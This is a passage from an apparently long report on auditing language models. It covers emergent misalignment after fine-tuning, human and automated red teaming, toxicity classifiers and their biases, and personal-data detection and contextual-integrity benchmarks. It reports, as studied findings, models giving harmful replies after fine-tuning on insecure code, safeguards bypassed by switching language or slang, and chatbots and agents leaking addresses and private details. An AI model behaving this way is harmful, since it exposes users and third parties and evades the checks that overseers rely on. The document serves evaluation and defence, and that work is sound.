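Further training can cause failures that have no obvious connection with what the developer changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful replies to prompts unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer who had fine-tuned a model to write code would naturally test its code, but might see no reason to check whether it had started producing abusive replies.

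Repeating a few of the old tests might not be enough either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the bad behaviour as broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that two models can have nearly the same overall rate of bad replies and misbehave in quite different ways. It also cautions that these rates depend on who or what judges the replies, and that fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse at everything, which can look like misbehaviour.

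These failures are partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal values as it processed a question before the fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. An auditor with white-box access could use these values to decide which questions to ask again, but they would not help with questions the auditor had never thought of.

### What people find that software misses

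Testing by hand is still useful. Software is good at searching for a failure, but only after somebody has described it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, makes this point about benchmarks, which measure only the harms that people already recognise. Microsoft's red team explores what new models can do and helps to define new categories of harm. For example, as chatbots became more persuasive, the team began to ask how somebody could misuse that ability. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers had 20 labels for the workers' attacks but still put many of the attacks under "Other".

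People also supply local knowledge. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise in which more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). No single organisation could test across so many languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. In the next exercise, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, so an audit in English alone would have understated the risk. The same article reports that safeguards which seem robust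 in English can fail when a user changes language or script, or uses local slang.

Few studies directly compare human and automated testing. On Crucible, users who automated some or all of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%, though they were sometimes faster. This difference probably overstates the benefit of automation. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up would mostly count as manual failures. People who can write an attack script may also already be better attackers.

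Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation. Their figures don't obviously support this, because users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who used only scripts solved 76.9%. But perhaps people mixed methods mainly on puzzles they had already failed to solve.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for combining people and language models, though for image generators and not chatbots. The study started with 1,000 prompts that people had written, which looked innocent but led to harmful images. For example, "Friday prayers" produced pictures of Muslims only, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. Language models then turned the originals into 27,650 new prompts, using strategies that the human writers had described. The new prompts succeeded about as often as the originals and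 mentioned 535 places instead of 58. Some of that variety must come from the larger number of prompts, but people would have needed far longer to write them.

Neither study was designed to test chatbots for abuse or leaks of personal data, so it is still unclear how people and software compare at finding these failures. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement rather than replace it. It also notes that red teaming has no standard measure of success, which makes the comparison harder.

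Many teams may not be making full use of human knowledge. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people, who stressed that what counts as harmful depends on law, language and culture. One thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would notice things that computer scientists overlook. Yet none of the 22 reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

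## How toxic text is recognised automatically

An audit can produce far more completions than people can read, so auditors pick out the toxic ones with a classifier, a program that gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The auditor chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every text that scores above it as toxic. If "The neighbour who borrowed my ladder is late" scores 0.02 and the version ending in "an idiot" scores 0.85, only the second counts as toxic.

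A classifier can mistakenly flag a harmless text (a false alarm) or let a toxic one through (a miss). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest method is to flag any text that contains a word from a list of slurs and profanities. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a text, but it misses abuse that contains no listed word. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) stopped GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing any word on such a list. On harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 fell only from 48% to 43%.

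A trained classifier learns from many texts that people have labelled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can then score texts that nobody has labelled.

The best-known trained classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective's early training data consisted of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the labelling instructions let people mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the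 published one.

Perspective is still running in October 2026 but will close on 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. It will not help users move to another tool.

No single tool has replaced Perspective in research. The most used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to use human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers with numbered versions.

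### Safety classifiers built on language models

Some of those downloadable classifiers are language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made the first model in its Llama Guard series. The researchers took opening prompts from conversations between Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers and Anthropic's chatbots, and generated new replies with one of Meta's models. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and noted the category of harm. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of these labelled examples.

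Llama Guard's input contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. The first token it produces is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score. Users can rewrite the categories without retraining the model. To train it to follow whatever list it receives, the researchers removed the violated categories from the list in some unsafe training examples and relabelled those examples as safe.

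On Meta's own test replies, Llama Guard scored 0.953, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.699 for Perspective. The maximum score is 1, and a higher score means catching more unsafe texts with fewer false alarms. Much of Llama Guard's lead probably came from being tested on the categories it had learned. Its lead was smaller on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts that none of the three had trained on, where it scored 0.626, against 0.588 for OpenAI's service and 0.532 for Perspective. OpenAI's service was slightly ahead on OpenAI's own test set.

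Later classifiers were trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 86,759 training examples for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama Guard series has reached version 4, which also checks images.

These classifiers still miss many harmful outputs. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 53% of harmful replies and WildGuard caught 72%, though those figures come from the makers of a rival classifier. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), an independent comparison, tested several classifiers on the same items from existing safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both comparisons include harms other than toxicity, and ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so the figures don't show how many insults these classifiers would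 miss.

### General models as judges

An auditor can also ask an ordinary language model whether a completion is toxic. This takes no extra training, only an instruction with a definition and perhaps a scale, like the 0-to-10 ratings that Skapars and Manino used for goblins. The results depend heavily on the model. Hu gave general models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked whether to flag each one:

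| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |

An auditor who used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge would conclude that nearly any model was toxic, while one who used OLMo-2-7B would miss half of the toxic text. The wording of the question also affects the judgements. Hu ran 12 further tests that swapped the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of them, a model that had mostly raised false alarms now mostly missed harmful items, or the reverse.

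The worst of these models are small and old. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 English texts for testing hate-speech classifiers. For each model, the average of its accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless texts was between 95% and 97%. HateCheck's texts are short and mostly explicit, though, so a long, sarcastic completion could be much harder to judge.

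### Measuring how toxic a model is

Auditors need a way to combine a classifier's scores for single completions into a figure for the whole model. Gehman and colleagues introduced two widely copied measures for this. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. For each prompt, they generated 25 completions of up to 20 tokens from every model they tested and scored them with Perspective.

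If sᵢⱼ is the score of completion *j* for prompt *i*, with *N* prompts and *k* completions for each, the measures are:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ) ≥ 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity is the toxicity score of the worst of *k* completions, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is how often at least one of the *k* completions is toxic. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%. On toxic prompts, these rose to 0.75 and 87%.

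Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic completion in *k* attempts, so it can be much higher than the share of completions that are toxic. Suppose the toxicity probability is 50% with 25 completions per prompt. If every completion has the same independent chance *q* of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.5, and *q* is only 2.7%. The average would be higher if some prompts were riskier than others, because a prompt with 20 toxic completions counts the same as a prompt with one. Toxicity probability also rises with *k*, so figures based on 25 completions aren't comparable with figures based on five.

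False alarms inflate this measure. If a classifier independently flags 1% of harmless completions, a model that never produced anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%. Perspective's errors were probably more common than that. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 completions themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for text written by people.

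*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a widely used benchmark, mainly reports the toxic fraction, the share of all completions that the classifier flags. This measure doesn't depend on *k*, but it is less informative about the worst case.

Continuing half a sentence for 20 tokens is also very unlike a conversation with a modern assistant. Skapars and Manino's simulated conversations were closer to real use. Auditors can calculate the older measures from such conversations too, as long as they report *k*, the threshold, and the exact classifier and instructions.

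### When toxic outputs are rare

Suppose 10 out of a million completions are toxic. A classifier catches 90% of the toxic completions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An auditor who simply counted flags would put the failure rate at about 0.1%, which is 100 times too high. The same classifier is much more useful when toxic completions are common:

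| Toxic completions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

A classifier works better in a search for bad prompts, which aims to produce many toxic completions, than in a test of how often a model fails in everyday use.

For half the flags in the first row to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. Typical benchmarks are too small to measure a rate that low. Hu's benchmark contains about 700 harmless items, so even a classifier that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate as high as 3/700, or 0.4%. Benchmark designers also deliberately include many confusing harmless items, so false alarms may be less common in everyday text than in benchmarks.

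The rarity of toxic text also affects what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw had adjusted them to match how often texts were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made this adjustment on data that was half toxic. In such data, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of texts are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

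Whether 1,000 false alarms are a fair price for nine true ones depends on the cost of a miss. Hu calculates the average cost per text as:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of harmful texts, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the example, the expected loss per text is about 0.001 + 0.000001λ with the classifier and 0.00001λ if nothing is flagged. The classifier is therefore worth using only if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could easily be acceptable in an audit, where a false alarm only means glancing at a harmless sentence, but it might not be in a product that blocks a user's answer at every false alarm.

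### Whose words classifiers misjudge

Classifier errors also affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research that found classifiers trained on common hate-speech data sets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in that dialect and 10,000 in standard American English through Toxic-BERT, the forerunner of Detoxify. The tweets in African American English scored 0.28 on average, compared with 0.15 for the others. Nobody had checked whether the tweets were harmless, so part of that gap could reflect their content. But in a pair of matched sentences about a man pointing a gun, the sentence scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second.

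Toxicity classifiers can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity when the name appears mostly in abusive training examples. Jigsaw reported that early versions of its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A later study found that Perspective rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Newer models may have less trouble with identity terms. Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, and the versions of each template differed only in which of seven groups they named. Differences between groups in false alarms on harmless sentences largely disappeared. The remaining problem was reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

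In the same experiment, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their decisions. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed hate against women, its explanation treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, whereas its explanation for the same statement about another group cited protected status. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision, but the gap in error rates doesn't depend on the explanations. Adding a definition that named sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

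Hatred expressed in polite language is easy to miss. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement, free of slurs and swear words, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Classifiers can overlook extreme statements too. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues repeatedly asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, to make statements about ethnic, national and religious groups more toxic. Nearly 80% of the resulting texts were not marked as dangerous by the model's built-in safety ratings, although many called for violence. This figure overstates the usual miss rate, because each run stopped once the ratings judged a text highly unsafe. Google has since strengthened the safeguards.

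Performance also varies by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 on Perspective, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Newer classifiers don't always perform best in English. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.1 in Arabic, 89.4 in English and 82.7 in Chinese, while Llama Guard 3 did worse in English than in any other language listed. The test texts may differ in difficulty between languages, but an auditor should still check each language separately rather than assume that English results apply to the others.

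Many errors come from missing context. Perspective scores a passage without the surrounding conversation, so it can rate a reply as insulting when the reply quotes an insult only to condemn it. An undocumented limit also meant that it scored only the first 501 characters. Llama Guard and general models can judge a whole conversation, which should help with quotations and sarcasm. They still can't tell whether the person using a slur belongs to the group it describes unless the text reveals it.

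### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020. The number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

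They also rescored existing completions from the 37 models in HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend saving every completion and rescoring old and new ones together. Perspective will no longer be available for rescoring after December, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record. A downloaded classifier can't be retrained without the auditor's knowledge, but its results can still change if its instructions are rewritten, so auditors need to record the instructions too.

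### Whose judgement defines toxicity

A classifier reproduces the judgement of whoever labelled its training data or wrote its instructions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Averaging the labels doesn't remove a bias that many raters share.

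Jigsaw avoids choosing between groups by defining toxicity according to whether a comment would drive people away. But people react differently to the same comment. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, so such posts evidently keep some readers engaged. They argue that researchers should define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and that a score should show how much people agree rather than the classifier's confidence.

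This would make disputed cases visible, but it requires more raters and more personal data about them, and an auditor still has to decide what level of agreement makes a completion a failure. Llama Guard offers a less demanding solution by letting each user write the definition, so it can suit both a children's app and a crime writer's assistant. But a company can then choose a definition that its own model passes, so the exact wording should be published with the results. A written definition also doesn't guarantee consistent judgments, since two models in Wang and Song's experiment applied the same one less strictly to hatred of women.

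### Reducing errors and what it costs

A lower threshold catches more toxic completions but also produces more false alarms. Suppose that, in the million-completion example, it raises the share caught from 90% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The auditor finds about one more toxic completion and has 9,000 more harmless ones to read.

A second classifier can remove false alarms if the auditor counts only texts that both flag. If two classifiers with the original error rates made independent mistakes, the false alarms would fall from 1,000 to about one, and the true alarms only from nine to eight. But real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In Wang and Song's tests, all four models were wrong on the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors concerned abuse of individuals, which the models classified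 as hate speech but HateCheck's labels did not, so adding more models would not have settled whether such abuse counts as hate speech.

Developers have used the toxicity classifier Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to test the finished models. Hateful text that Perspective misses can therefore enter the training data and also go undetected in the final test. Testing with a different classifier can expose errors that Perspective misses.

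The most direct way to remove false alarms is to have people review the flagged texts. At half a minute each, one person could read the 1,009 flagged completions in about eight and a half hours, but would not find the one toxic completion among the 998,991 that the classifier passed. Reviewers could instead read the texts about which the classifier is least certain. When Hu assigned the least certain half to people, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo-2-7B still misclassified 25%. For a million completions, reading half would take one person about two years of full-time work.

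Repeatedly reading highly toxic text can also do reviewers lasting psychological harm. Auditors can limit that exposure by reviewing only a sample, but they shouldn't skip review when software has searched for high-scoring completions, because some of those may be inoffensive text that the classifier scored wrongly.

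## How a disclosure of private information is recognised

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Mill Lane." To decide whether this is a private-information output, an auditor has to find out whether the text looks like personal data, whether it is true of a real person, and whether it was wrong to disclose it in this conversation. Software can usually tell whether text looks like personal data. To check whether it is true, the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the training data. To judge whether the disclosure was wrong, the auditor needs to know something about who asked and why.

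### Finding text that looks like personal data

The simplest detectors match patterns. A pattern for US Social Security numbers matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits. A computer can run such patterns over billions of words, but they also match many other strings with the same format.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used an improved set of patterns to search for personal information in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Their estimates imply that about 77% of the matches for email addresses were correct, compared with 57% for IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and 22% for US phone numbers. For example, 2147483647 looks like a Dallas phone number but is the largest whole number that many computer programs can store.

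A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real items that it finds. Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall, which would have meant reading whole documents for items the patterns had missed. The Pile contains a lot of code and part numbers, so the same patterns would probably be more precise on ordinary chatbot replies.

Names and street addresses have no fixed pattern, so developers find them with named-entity recognition. A trained model labels words as people, places or organisations based on the words around them. It can label "Paris" as a person in "Paris rang her mother", but it does not label phone numbers. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines named-entity recognition with pattern matching.

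Some newer detectors detect only personal data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, can run on a laptop. It gives each token one of eight labels, such as "private phone" or "account number", or no label. It picks the most likely sequence of labels for the whole passage, so "14 Mill Lane" is marked as one address rather than three fragments. Detectors in the GLiNER family take category names as part of their input, so a user can add "patient number" without retraining the model.

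Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared these approaches on two sets of synthetic text: AI4Privacy, and medical consultations from a benchmark called SPY. A detector got credit for an item only if it marked where the item began and ended. The scores combine precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high:

| Detector | AI4Privacy | SPY medical |
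|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 0.855 | 0.464 |
| GLiNER | 0.577 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction to list personal data | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| Presidio | 0.431 | 0.273 |
| Named-entity recognition alone | 0.269 | 0.111 |

GPT-4o, by now an old general model, did best on the medical text, where it found 95% of the personal data. Uppala thinks it lost points on AI4Privacy by misjudging where items began or ended. Such errors would hardly matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether a completion contains a phone number.

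### Why the measurements disagree

In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, the tool's developers, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), report a precision of 94% and a recall of 98% on PII-Masking-300k, another synthetic benchmark, but only 41% precision and 80% recall on SPY. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, also tested Privacy Filter on SPY and found a precision of about 26% and a recall of about 66%. Their own detector did somewhat better, at about 35% and 70%.

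The two sets of SPY results differ partly because de Bourcy and colleagues counted tokens, while Zaratiana and colleagues gave no credit for an item with the wrong boundaries. Precision is low in both, partly because SPY's labels cover personal information only if it is about the person who wrote the text. If a patient mentions her sister's name and a detector flags it, that counts as a mistake, even though an auditor would want to know about the sister too.

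A different problem in AI4Privacy is that some labels have no support in the surrounding text. For example, "YV9022888" is labelled as a passport number in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which doesn't mention a passport. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used a language model to relabel the whole test set under written definitions that require supporting context for ambiguous numbers. For passports, driving licences, credit cards, Social Security numbers and tax numbers, between 59% and 86% of the items labelled in either version were labelled only in the original.

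These differences can greatly change a detector's score. Hsu and Berlin's own detector found 92% of Social Security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the old ones, with the same output. Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, reviewed a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed and agreed with about 70% of the removals. The new labels are therefore probably better, but still open to dispute. They also favour Hsu and Berlin's detector, which was trained on the same definitions, although it still had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels.

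Context matters to the detectors as well as to the labels. de Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on about 3,500 short English examples, some with a clue such as "This is my home landline number" and some with only the number or address itself. They measured these recalls:

| Type of data | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Person's name | 89% | 99% | 96% |
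| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Street address | 21% | 41% | 37% |

Privacy Filter missed more than half of the addresses even when a clue identified them as addresses. This is the most important row in the table for an auditor worried about a chatbot that gives out home addresses, as Grok did. The test is harsh, though, because longer text gives a detector more context. In Uppala's tests, the F1 score for addresses was 0.85 on AI4Privacy but 0.30 on customer-support messages, so an auditor should check a detector on completions from the model under test before relying on it.

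Detectors miss more private information when it is in an unusual format. Privacy Filter found 67% of items when the digits were written as words ("two six eight") and 63% when extra spaces separated them. It tended to mistake "Charlie" and "Oscar" for people when email addresses were spelled out in the phonetic alphabet. Hsu and Berlin's detector also missed more in some languages. For credit card, tax and Social Security numbers that both sets of labels covered, it found at least 97% in each of six European languages but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

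An auditor who can label a few hundred examples can train a detector that outperforms any of these used without further training. Uppala found that an older open model overtook Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on about 500 labelled examples, though on the medical text it needed about 1,000 and the advantage was tiny. The detector also learns whatever definition of private information the labels follow, which is useful only if that definition matches the audit target.

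Because each method misses different things, companies often combine patterns, named-entity recognition and classifiers, as *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes. The false alarms from combined detectors add up. Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds so that each category of personal data produced false flags in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. With all 12 categories switched on, up to 1,200 of those conversations could still have a false flag.

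### Telling real data from invented data

A detector can find every phone number in a model's completions without identifying which ones belong to real people. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model from 2021, 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to" and let it continue. On average over three such runs, the model produced 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which 27 were real addresses from its training data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 were in the training data. Counting every well-formed string as a leak would have overstated the verified leakage by a factor of about 60.

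The check was possible because GPT-Neo's training data is public. It includes the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Makhlouf and colleagues made a reference list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original emails and in the version used for training. They needed both because preparing the training data had removed some of the original text.

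The model's other training data also contains addresses, so an address that isn't on the list may still be real, and 27 is a minimum count of the real ones. A match may also be a guess rather than a memory, since a model that has learned that Enron addresses take the form first.last@enron.com can produce one from a name. Phone numbers can be guessed too. A random ten-digit number has almost no chance of matching a list of 27,262, but the odds are much better if a company has 2,000 lines that share their first six digits. A model that has learned only those six digits has 10,000 possible endings, so one guess in five will be a real number.

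Whether the model memorised a person's number or guessed it makes no difference to that person, but it matters to the developer, because removing a record from the training data does not prevent a correct guess.

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so an outside auditor has to check completions against something else. If the suspected source is a document or database that the model can read, the auditor can compare the completion with it. The auditor can also fill a test database with fictional customers, which is better because a match shows where the data came from without exposing anyone. For facts about real people, volunteers can ask the model about themselves and check the answers, which is how the Norwegian man found the false story that he had been convicted.

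The auditor also has to check that the facts belong to the same person. A chatbot might say that Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Mill Lane, a real address where somebody else lives. An auditor who searched only for the address would count this as a disclosure about Dana, when the person at risk is the actual resident. Grok did something similar when it returned details of people with similar names.

Perez and colleagues found that the Gopher chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details, so anyone who called one would have reached an unrelated person or organisation.

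Auditors should count invented data separately but not discard it, because it can also harm people. A single total for "personal data found" mixes leaks, wrong numbers and slander, which have different causes and need different fixes.

### When a true disclosure is wrong

Even a correct address from a real customer database may be exactly what the reader needs. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether disclosing it is wrong depends on who shares it with whom and on what terms.

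Suppose Dana Whitlock is a customer of a plumbing firm, and the firm's chatbot can read its customer records. The chatbot writes the same sentence, "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Mill Lane", to two people:

| | Reply to the plumber | Reply to a caller |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm's chatbot | The firm's chatbot |
| Subject | Dana Whitlock | Dana Whitlock |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
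| Recipient | The plumber assigned to her boiler | A man who says he is an old friend |
| Terms of sharing | She gave it so that the firm could do the repair | She never agreed to the firm's passing it on |

The reply is harmless when it goes to the plumber, who needs it to do his job, but it is a breach, and possibly a dangerous one, when it goes to the caller. A pattern, Privacy Filter or a search of the customer database would treat both replies the same way, because the words are identical and equally true. To tell them apart, the auditing objective has to score the completion together with the conversation, the user's identity and the firm's rules.

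de Bourcy and colleagues mention that OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. That helps with a president's address but not with Dana's, which is private in both replies.

The norms aren't always this clear. If the plumber asks for the address again six months after the repair, he may want to honour a guarantee, or he may have no legitimate reason to ask. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the chatbot should answer without asking why. An auditor can set a rule for such cases in advance, for example that staff may see addresses only for open jobs, and then score the chatbot against it.

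### Testing whether models pass on what they know

Researchers have built several benchmarks on contextual integrity. Two early ones, ConfAIde and CI-Bench, use invented situations to test whether a model can tell when sharing information is appropriate, according to *MPCI-Bench* (2026). PrivaCI-Bench takes its norms from laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on health data.

A model that correctly answers quiz questions about privacy may still disclose private information in an email. PrivacyLens (2024) therefore tests models as agents, which use tools such as email on someone's behalf. AgentDAM tests agents that carry out tasks on realistic websites. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM puts sensitive data in the task prompt and counts any use of that data as a leak, whoever receives it. A program can score this easily by looking for the data in what the agent does, but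 the benchmark can't recognise a proper disclosure. If it listed Dana's address as sensitive, it would count both the reply to the plumber and the reply to the caller as leaks.

*CI-Work* (2026) handles this better by testing agents on office tasks that require some disclosure. Each task normally includes four pieces of information the agent needs to pass on and four it should withhold, for a total of 1,000 pieces across all tasks. The violation rate, presumably the share of tasks in which something sensitive got out, ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

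Agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (0.40, where 1 would be perfect). An agent that never sent anything would leak nothing, so a leak rate means little unless the auditor also reports how much of the necessary information the agent passed on. *CI-Work* used GPT-5.2 both to write the tasks and to judge the results, so a type of leak that GPT-5.2 doesn't recognise could be absent from the tasks and missed in the judging.

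DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 also date from early 2025, and newer models may do better, but they have not solved the problem. *AgentCIScope* (2026) shows a violation by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. A human-resources employee had asked the agent to send an update about a job candidate using material from Gmail and Google Docs. This single example does not show how often such failures happen.

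Office agents also keep working after one task ends. According to *PrivacyFlow*, no benchmark had followed a single agent through a series of tasks while its surroundings changed. If an agent reads about a colleague's illness on Monday and mentions it in a meeting invitation on Thursday, a test that ends on Monday would miss the disclosure.

Chatbots that answer questions from a collection of documents can leak private information simply by including somebody's details in an answer. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) tested such a system with a filter that removed emails, phone numbers and nine-digit numbers from its replies. The filter suppressed those but did little to stop names and addresses from leaking. For 87.5% of 40 documents that contained a target name or address, at least one of three wordings of an English question made the system reveal it.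 The rate was 77.5% for German questions and 75% for Arabic.

The researchers then added a language model that judged each incoming question before the system answered. With this second filter, they saw no leaks of names or addresses in English, Chinese or German, a few in Arabic and considerably more in Swahili. The judge's instructions covered only English, which may explain why it missed Swahili questions. No leaks in 40 documents is a good result, but the test was small, and by the 3/m rule the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

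### Facts that a model infers

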